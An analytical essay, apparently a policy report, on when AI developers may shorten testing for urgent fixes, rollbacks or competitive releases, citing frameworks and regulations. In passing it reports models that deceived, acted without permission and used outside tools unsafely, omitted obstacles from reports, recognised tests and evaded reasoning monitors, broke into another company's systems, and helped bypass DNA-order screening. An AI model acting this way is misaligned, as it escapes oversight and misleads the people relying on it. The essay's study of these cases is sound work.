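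An old version may also contain a security hole that the update closed. Restoring it can be more dangerous than never having updated, because attackers can compare the two versions to find out what changed. Going back to an older chatbot can also bring back a weakness. If OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor to fix a fault in its tone, the share of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests that the model did not refuse would rise from 8.5% to 41%. The company could offset some of this with stricter filters, but it would then need to test the new combination of model and filters.

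Finally, users and other software may have come to depend on the new version. The new version may store data in a form the old one can't read, or customers may have rebuilt their own products around a feature the old one lacks. Knight had this problem within hours because its customers were already sending orders meant for the new code. Rolling back usually gets harder each week, which is a problem when a fault takes weeks to notice.

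An owner can keep the option of going back to the old version open for longer by running both versions side by side for a fixed period, making sure the old one can read the new one's data, and practising the switch. The owner may also be able to send only the affected requests to the old version. For example, if an update to a chatbot has damaged its medical advice, the developer could route medical questions to the previous model and leave everything else on the new one. This is less disruptive than a full rollback, but it depends on a classifier to recognise medical questions, and the classifier will miss some.

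In a few cases the owner can neither contain the fault nor go back to the old version. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients to see first, and a new illness has made its rankings unreliable. If there are too few nurses to rank patients by hand, switching the model off could do more harm than the fault, and the old version would make the same mistakes. Waiting for a test could well do more harm than the test would prevent, and a rule that always forbids untested repairs would then lead to deaths.

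## Competition as a reason to shorten testing

When a rival releases a better model, a developer's existing model still works as well as before, so there is nothing to contain or roll back. The developer may still want to release its next version earlier than planned and cut testing to do so. The argument for this has three premises: the rival's model will be on the market whatever the developer does; the developer will lose users, revenue and influence over safety in the industry if it falls behind; and the tests it drops would probably have found little.

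### The rival will release anyway

OpenAI's experience in July 2025 supports the first premise. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that the company postponed the imminent release of a model whose weights anyone could download, for the second time that summer, to run more safety tests. Samaa TV reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K2 model the same day. People who wanted to run a powerful model themselves could use Kimi K2 instead of waiting for OpenAI's model.

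Whether this makes a delay pointless depends on the harm. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds fairly little. But flattery, invented facts and agents that exceed their instructions mostly harm the people who use the faulty model, so delaying an update can still protect a company's own users even if a rival's model has the same faults.

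Developers can also both end up worse off even when each is right about its rival. Suppose a developer that skips a test takes 10 units of business from a rival that keeps testing, but loses an average of 3 units to faults. If the rival tests, the developer gains 7 by skipping. If the rival skips the test too, the developer loses 3 by skipping and 10 by testing. Skipping is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both skip the test and lose 3 units each. Neither would have lost anything if both had tested.

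One developer's restraint does not reliably lead another to show restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A developer that expects to wait alone has a real complaint, but that is a better reason for a rule that binds both companies than for dropping the test.

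### What falling behind costs

Customers can switch models quickly. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, wrote that some users had left OpenAI for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 because of its price and quality. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes visibly falling behind a competitor more costly. Supporters of shorter testing also argue that a leading developer can study the safety of the strongest models and has more influence over government rules.

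But a short delay matters less when new models arrive every few weeks, because a rival's lead may last only until the next release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck speed". The claim about influence is also hard to test, and a developer could use it to justify cutting every test. It is most convincing where a careless rival would otherwise dominate the market for years.

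Losing a sale is not usually an emergency in the sense used so far, because a rival gains most of what the developer loses. The strongest argument for an exception is that the rival's model is more dangerous, so each customer who switches to it is worse off or puts others at risk.

Suppose a developer with 100 million users needs 14 more days for testing. Each day, 20,000 of them leave for a rival whose model does 1 extra unit of harm a day per 100,000 users. By the end of the tests, 280,000 people have left, which has caused about 20 units of harm. The developer's update has a 10% chance of containing an equally harmful fault, which would reach all 100 million users and last 14 days if the developer skipped the tests. Tests that catch 60% of such faults would prevent 840 units of harm on average, so the developer should run them.

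The delay would be a mistake, however, if all 280,000 people who leave spent a year with the rival and its model remained worse throughout, because they would then suffer more than 1,000 units of harm. Neither condition looks likely while both companies keep replacing their models, but a developer would have to show both before calling lost customers an emergency. It would also have to show that the rival's model is more dangerous, which it is badly placed to judge fairly.

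A developer could also be about to go out of business, which would harm customers who depend on its service. That would be a better reason to rush than a poor quarter, but cutting costs or finding new investors would usually be less risky for users than releasing an untested model.

### Reports of shortened testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shortened its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff told the newspaper that the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

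In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. One tester of GPT-4 said that testers had found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both reports relied heavily on unnamed people, and those unhappy with the schedule were presumably more willing to talk. But while OpenAI disputed that the shorter tests were worse, it did not deny that testing had become shorter.

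That reply is partly right. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. People could not have checked that many tasks by hand in a reasonable time. Automation helps much less with faults that nobody has described yet, because someone first has to notice them and write a test.

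In the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson explained in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that it was "not a frontier model". Without a card, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI skipped any tests. That month the company also decided to stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). This decision removed the check from every later launch, whereas shortening a test for one launch affects only that launch. Neither change can be traced to a particular rival.

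The "code red" of December 2025 has a clearer link to competition. After Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later, on December 11. According to press accounts, some employees had wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped the release but was not the reason for its timing.

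OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for the two previous versions. This doesn't show how long the tests took, since a company can run the same tests in less time. Someone who wants more time to improve a model also doesn't necessarily want more time to test it for danger. The code red is good evidence that a rival can change a developer's priorities within days, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety test.

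SecureBio, an outside tester that studies biological risks, published the dates of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to the model on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

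| Model | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | About a week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Days, compared with months earlier | Tests by staff and outside groups |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | 18 days | SecureBio's biological tests, from first access to final report |

The three rows describe different tests, so they don't show that testing time recovered. Eighteen days is longer than the shortest testing periods reported in 2025 but far shorter than the months that testers remember having in 2023. SecureBio's experience also may not be typical.

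### What the dropped tests might have found

The third premise, that the missing tests would have found little, has some support. More of the same testing would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. Dangerous knowledge also changes little between some versions. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, with no clear jump. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that had skipped this test and assumed no change would have been nearly right.

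The best objection comes from the same assessment, in which SecureBio asked the model for help getting dangerous genetic material past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused every such request, even with their external filters switched off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the method, which a user might be able to apply to the original sequence.

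SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The complete product, with filters, had refused all of them throughout, so ordinary users would not have received this help even without SecureBio's report. But someone who got past the filters would have faced almost no other safeguards.

A four-day test was therefore enough to find a serious regression that nobody could have inferred from the model's biology scores, but SecureBio needed the second round to check the repair. A developer that cuts outside testing to a few days can learn of a regression and still release a fix that no outsider has examined.

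The premise is also flawed because how often a test finds something doesn't determine how much the test is worth. Staff may come to regard a test that stops only one release in 20 as a formality, even if that release would have done great harm. A developer under pressure is also likely to drop the test that takes longest, even if other tests find less.

### When a rival's release can lower the required safeguards

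Some developers include clauses about competition in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers they test for and what protection each requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements for a particular kind of risk if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards against that risk.

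The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards only under four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's release has really changed the risk. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Daily AI Bites' *BETRAYAL*, a hostile commentary, overstated the clause by describing it as making competitive pressure a valid reason to lower safety standards. The conditions concern danger to the world, and losing customers would not meet them. The clause also covers safeguards, such as filters and access restrictions, and does not excuse OpenAI from testing. The company would have to test the model to know which safeguards it needed.

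The reasoning behind the clause is strongest for misuse. If attackers can already use an equally capable model without protections, strict filters on a second model inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks. The reasoning fails if the second model is more capable, cheaper or easier to use, because attackers would gain by switching to it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should exclude such cases, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

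A requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a careless rival's stop 60%. The first developer could let its rate fall to 65% and still meet the requirement. If every company had the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard, and the others would stay only slightly above it.

Other developers have made similar reservations. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for a time let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. The new version is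 more open about which promises depend on competitors, but it leaves fewer protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain alone.

None of these provisions makes a rival's launch an emergency. To use OpenAI's clause properly, a developer would have to examine the rival's model, compare both sets of safeguards and estimate the combined risk. That would probably take longer than many of the tests the developer might be tempted to skip.

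### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It did worse on alignment tests, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception. It was also worse at staying within what users had authorised. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Reece, that the model would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes turn to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

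These faults may have had the same cause as the model's strengths. Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. A model that seldom stops to ask permission will finish more tasks alone, so a benchmark that counts finished tasks could give a higher score for the same behaviour that the safety tests penalised. A developer that skipped the alignment tests and ran only the capability tests would have seen the improvement but missed the faults.

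OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model anyway. It announced the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes, and Anthropic's cheaper model was attracting customers. This was also the second time in two months that testing had affected OpenAI's flagship. On August 7, the company had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to expand its safety tests because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released that model less than four weeks later, on September 3.

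The decision is good evidence that competition does not always override test results, since a leading developer gave up a planned release in a crowded market after its tests went badly. The result also counts against the premise that late tests find little, because the faults appeared in a successor to a model that OpenAI had released only 25 days earlier and described as better aligned than the one before.

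The choice is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do under greater pressure. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released other models in the same generation, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The choice would have been much harder if the existing model had been failing or if OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

Caution may also have been the better commercial choice. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another incident would have badly damaged a company preparing to sell shares. A developer can withhold a dangerous model out of concern for the public, for its own reputation or for both, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone. The motive matters for predicting the next case, because a fault that users enjoy, such as flattery, threatens a company's reputation much less than an agent that breaks into someone's accounts.

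The case also does not show whether OpenAI's testing time was adequate. A short test can find a large fault, and the public sees when a company stops a release but not which faults its tests miss. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

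### What changed by November

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra did not leave OpenAI far behind its competitors. It released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days later, on November 17, at a price a fifth lower than GPT-6 Astra's and equal to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI reported that the new model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). The comparison left out nine tasks for Fable, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many customers the company lost during those fifty days.

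The new model did not fully fix the honesty problem. According to the system card highlights listed by Mowshowitz, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might finish a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing.

OpenAI therefore doesn't require every version to be at least as honest as the last on every test. A less strict standard is reasonable, since almost every update makes something worse, and failing to report an obstacle is usually less serious than accessing a service without permission. But the company withheld one model partly for deception and released the next with a narrower regression in honest reporting. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to judge whether the standard had changed.

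Similar scores may also mean less than they did in September. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and argues that unchanged scores therefore indicate a decline. That is plausible, although a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford made the related point that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause. A developer that repairs a withheld model quickly under competitive pressure therefore needs some tests that it did not use in the repair.

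*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. Barez also called for independent oversight. Outside control would make a rival's launch less likely to shorten a developer's tests, because whoever decided on the release would not lose revenue by waiting. It would work only if the same rule applied to the rival and if reviewers could finish within days when a release was urgent for reasons other than money.

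## When a changed model has to be evaluated again

Any testing rule, whether from a developer or a government, has to say which updates it covers. Treating every new line in a system prompt as a new model would make developers repeat months of tests for almost no benefit, but if no update counted, a developer could have one version assessed and then gradually turn it into a very different model. Most rules therefore apply to material changes, meaning changes large enough that the old test results may no longer describe the model.

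### Four ways to measure a change

A rule can require a new evaluation when a change uses enough computing power, raises the model's capability enough, comes long enough after the last assessment, or gives the model a new use. An update can be harmful without meeting any of these conditions.

| Measure | Typical threshold | Harmful update that stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Four times that of the last tested model | Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial advice |
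| Capability | A clear rise in dangerous skills | The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested |
| Time | Six months | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Intended use | A new purpose | Waymo's software of August 2025 |

Computing power is the easiest to measure but the least useful for judging small updates. Suppose the training on financial advice used 6 million tokens (word fragments). Meta had trained the original model on about 15 trillion, so the extra training would have added roughly 0.00004% to the computing power. That training still made 40.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Reaching a threshold of four times the original computing power would have taken about 45 trillion more tokens.

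A capability threshold would have missed the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra because the model had become far more likely to help with a dangerous task but not much better at biology.

Evaluating models every six months would very probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week. A developer that makes five major updates a year would normally release two or three between assessments. A rule that requires a new evaluation only when the intended use changes would not have covered the Waymo software that made cars drive past stopped school buses, because the cars were still used as taxis.

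A rule about intended use would require a new evaluation in some cases where rules based on weights, capability scores or the date of the last assessment would not. For example, if a hospital starts using an unchanged chatbot to rank emergency patients, earlier tests of ordinary conversation provide little evidence about whether the rankings are safe.

A rule can require a new assessment when an update crosses the threshold on any of the four measures. Such a rule would still have missed every update in the table, because the changes were in the model's behaviour. To notice such changes, a developer has to run at least a short behavioural test after each update, then use the result to decide whether to run a longer one.

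### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise

Developers have moved away from using computing power and fixed timers to decide when to test a model again. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as computing power, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. It had started with three months, but found that this made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

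According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is one reason computing power has become a poorer guide. The framework covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The small updates it covers include those with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But OpenAI can detect such an increase only by measuring it, so it has to do some testing to know whether a small update is exempt.

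OpenAI also requires a new evaluation when it significantly changes how people can use a model, such as by releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Every covered model gets a set of automated tests, and the group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert red teaming.

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A flattering chatbot would not need a new assessment under these rules, however many people used it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI was still using it to classify Astra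 on September 1.

The April 17 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest procedure. After further training, Google compares the new model's size, origins, input types and general test scores with those of the last one it fully assessed. It may also run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google must do a new full assessment if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

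This is close to the short test that the earlier examples show is needed after every update, but it is designed to detect gains in capability. A version that had only stopped refusing dangerous requests could therefore pass. Google partly guards against this by separately assessing the safeguards of models that have already reached a danger level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies mainly on regular reports. The version that took effect on July 8 commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it will publish an analysis of any new public model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. This rule sets when Anthropic must publish an analysis, not when it must test. Anthropic also publishes system cards with its releases, and the one for Fable 5.1 and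 Mythos 5.1 shows that it tests more than the policy requires.

At all three companies, the developer's own employees decide whether a change is material. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for this, and the criticism applies equally to the other two. Under time pressure, an employee who wants to release an update can argue that it is too small to need an assessment, which is easier than arguing for an exception to a rule that clearly applies.

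### Europe's code and urgent fixes

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A developer that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, the tools it can use, or its propensity to behave in certain ways. This requirement is broader than the companies' own rules. It would cover a model that had stopped refusing requests for help with weapons, even if its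 knowledge of weapons had not increased.

If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that still apply, so the assessment for a small update could be short.

The code has no explicit exception for urgent changes. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends a shorter one justifying the release. However, the developer must still do the assessment before the release.

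Read strictly, the code could delay a repair while the faulty model stays in use. A developer that discovers a fault has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report, but if the repair materially changes the model's behaviour, the developer would have to finish the assessment before releasing it. The better reading is that a change which only reduces the risk does not undermine the reasons for accepting that risk, so the change should not need a full assessment first. The Commission supports this approach by asking readers to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk.

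That reading would cover a stricter filter or a rollback to an assessed version fairly well. It is less safe for a repair that changes the weights, because the developer has to assume that the repair has no harmful side effects before testing for them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules, is narrower than the code on one point. Developers must normally send an updated report on their most capable models every six months, but the European Commission excuses them if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI writes that it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and leaves out the other two conditions. A model that had become more deceptive but no more capable would need a new report under the code, but might not under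 OpenAI's wording. OpenAI also has a general duty to update the report when the report's reasoning no longer holds, which should still cover a serious case.

OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. These tests could catch many of the faults that the other triggers miss, but OpenAI does not commit to running them.

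### California leaves the definition to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

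The law requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but sets no threshold itself. Google's framework uses the phrase "substantial modification" and ties it to the two conditions about capability, presumably because of this requirement. OpenAI's governance framework sets out when the company will update its European report but gives no separate test for a substantial modification in California.

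Lawmakers would find it hard to write a threshold that stayed sensible for years, so letting developers choose their own has an advantage. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders check whether a company followed it. But developers then have a reason to choose a vague or lenient one, and two companies could make the same change and have to disclose different amounts of information to the public.

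SB 53 would rarely delay an urgent fix. It sets no waiting period, and a developer can publish the report on the day of the release. The developer still has to run any particular tests it has promised in its framework, because the law also requires it to follow that framework.

### Approving medical updates in advance

In 2022 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each.

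In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks the maker for a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing protocol covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and how the update will reach users.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided the new version still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. If the new version meets this and the plan's other conditions, the company can release it without returning to the FDA. Otherwise, the company cannot release it under the plan. Training the software to look for tumours would give it a new use, so the company would need a new application.

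The main benefit in an emergency is that the company and the FDA have already agreed on the tests and the pass marks. Nobody has to decide under time pressure whether a score of 94% is good enough, and staff who want to release the update cannot easily lower the standard.

The plan helps only with changes that somebody foresaw. A chatbot developer could plan for a stricter filter or extra training to make the model refuse more cyberattack requests, but probably not for a fault that nobody had imagined. Tests chosen in advance can also miss problems that their authors didn't think of. OpenAI could have written a plan in early 2025 for making better use of users' feedback, with tests of helpfulness and accuracy, and the flattering version of GPT-4o might well have passed them. An outside reviewer with several weeks to read the plan would have been more likely to ask about flattery than staff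 deciding on a release.

A chatbot is also harder to fit into such a plan than the stroke detector, because many of the questions it receives have no agreed correct answer and retraining it on one subject can change its answers on unrelated ones.

The FDA's 2017 software guidance also exempts some changes. If a device was cleared through the agency's most common route, its maker generally needs no new application for a change made only to restore the device to its last cleared specification, or only to strengthen its cybersecurity. The first exemption is a sensible example to follow for rollbacks, because the FDA has already reviewed the version that the maker is restoring.

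### Trading algorithms must have an off switch

Trading algorithms can lose large sums within minutes. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have clear methods for testing a trading algorithm before the firm first uses it or substantially updates it. The tests must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must record what each material change was, who made it and who approved it.

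The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market. Before deployment, it limits the number of financial instruments the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it can use. These limits resemble a staged rollout, but they restrict how much damage the algorithm can do rather than how many people receive it. The firm can therefore estimate its largest likely loss even if the tests have missed a fault.

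The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. A working limit on positions would have greatly reduced Knight Capital's loss in 2012.

The regulation offers no faster route for urgent updates. A firm that finds a fault can stop trading within seconds and then test the repair as usual. This works because an algorithm that has stopped trading usually does little harm to anyone except its owner. Stopping first would work less well for a model that people depend on from hour to hour.

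The regulation does not define a substantial update, so trading firms have to decide for themselves what counts as one, as AI developers do. Misjudging this matters less in trading because the limits and the off switch apply whether or not the firm calls an update substantial.

### The American arrangement of June 2026

Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes an officially voluntary arrangement that works like a licensing system in practice. The arrangement began with an executive order on June 2, 2026, which called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create a licensing requirement.

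Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order tells national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough for the framework to cover it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

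Whether an urgent fix would have to wait therefore depends partly on a document that outsiders cannot read. The order concerns unreleased models, so it probably would not cover a rollback, which restores a model the public has already used. It probably would not cover a new system prompt or a stricter filter either, because these leave the model itself unchanged. It is less clear whether the order would cover a retrained version, which has new weights and might have gained new abilities. Thirty days is the maximum period of access, so the government could finish sooner or a developer could offer less time.

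If a fix did have to wait the full 30 days, the delay could do a lot of harm. In the earlier worked example, the faulty model causes 10 units of harm a day, so the wait would cause 300. The fix has a 10% chance of a serious fault and the test catches 60% of such faults, so a 30-day test would prevent more harm than it caused only if releasing a seriously faulty fix did more than 5,000 units of harm. If the developer could contain the present harm to 2 units a day, that threshold would fall to 1,000.

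The government's test would also be useful for only some repairs. If a developer retrains a model to stop it flattering people, a test of cyberattack skills would almost certainly not show whether the repair worked or made the model less honest. Waiting for the test would protect people only from an unexpected rise in those skills. The test is much more relevant if the repair closes a gap that criminals are using to plan attacks, but the gap stays open while the developer waits.

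### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. It calls the government's action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, which would explain why it withdrew the models for everyone.

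The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the action to security fears. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was continuing its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and was not especially frightened by the model. The administration could have had both motives, and the decision alone is not enough to establish either.

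The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. It is not clear what Anthropic or the government checked in that time, or whether Anthropic changed the models, their filters or only the rules about who could use them. New filters would need different tests from retrained models, and if nothing had changed, the government would have needed new evidence that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

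Like containment, the withdrawal stopped any harm from the models without anyone having to diagnose a fault. It also took the models away from people using them safely. If the concern was one kind of cyberattack, a stricter filter on Fable might have dealt with it with much less disruption, although the government may have known of a danger that filters could not control.

The government shaped another release two weeks after the withdrawal. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government. A limited first release can be a sensible precaution, but developers would find it hard to plan urgent repairs to models already in use under what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

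The government could remove much of this uncertainty, without revealing its classified tests, by publishing a list of changes that developers can make immediately. Good candidates would be restoring an earlier version that the government has not objected to, tightening a filter and switching off a feature, because none of these normally gives the public a more capable model.

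## The least that should be checked before an urgent release

A developer with an urgent repair could evaluate it fully before releasing it, release it at once and rely on a fast rollback, or run a few fixed checks, release it, and finish the evaluation afterwards. The last option needs a minimum gate, the smallest set of checks that every release must pass, however urgent.

### Full evaluation, fast rollback or a minimum gate

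The case for fully evaluating every change is that nobody can tell which changes are harmless without testing them. A rule without exceptions also prevents arguments among staff during an emergency. Outsource Accelerator reports that former OpenAI employees objected to the company's testing of earlier snapshots, and that one called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one evaluated. China comes fairly close to requiring a full check. Under rules described in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

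Testing delays the repair. In the earlier worked example, the faulty model does 10 units of harm a day, and the repair has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would do 1,000 units of harm. Even a perfect evaluation would prevent only 100 units on average, so it is worth waiting for only if it takes less than ten days.

Supporters of fast release point out that tests find only what somebody thought to look for. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o rollback that its evaluations won't catch everything, and that real use helps it notice subtle changes such as a shift in tone. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a software delivery research programme, reports no evidence that formal review by outsiders lowers the share of changes that fail. Slow approval also leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, studied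 more than a million technology changes by financial firms in 2019. According to its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer and milder failures. Those firms may also have had newer systems, which the regulator separately linked to successful changes.

But DORA recommends that colleagues review each change and that automated tests run continuously, so that the ordinary release process is fast enough for emergencies. It does not recommend releasing untested changes. A rollback, like monitoring, can replace a test only when the harm is reversible. If a rollback cuts the possible loss from 1,000 to 100, the two-day test in the example would prevent an expected loss of 6 units but cause a loss of 20, so the developer should skip the test.

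The Federal Reserve's exception for urgent use in SR 26-2 is the nearest official version of a gate followed by full evaluation, but it sets no minimum that the model must pass first. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes such a minimum for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Its "compatibility gates" block an update until it meets thresholds the company has set for its own uses.

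A gate followed by full evaluation is usually the best of these options for a repair that changes a model's weights. It catches the large faults that a few hours of testing can find, and it doesn't leave users with the old fault for weeks. How well the gate works depends on which tests it includes.

### What the gate should contain

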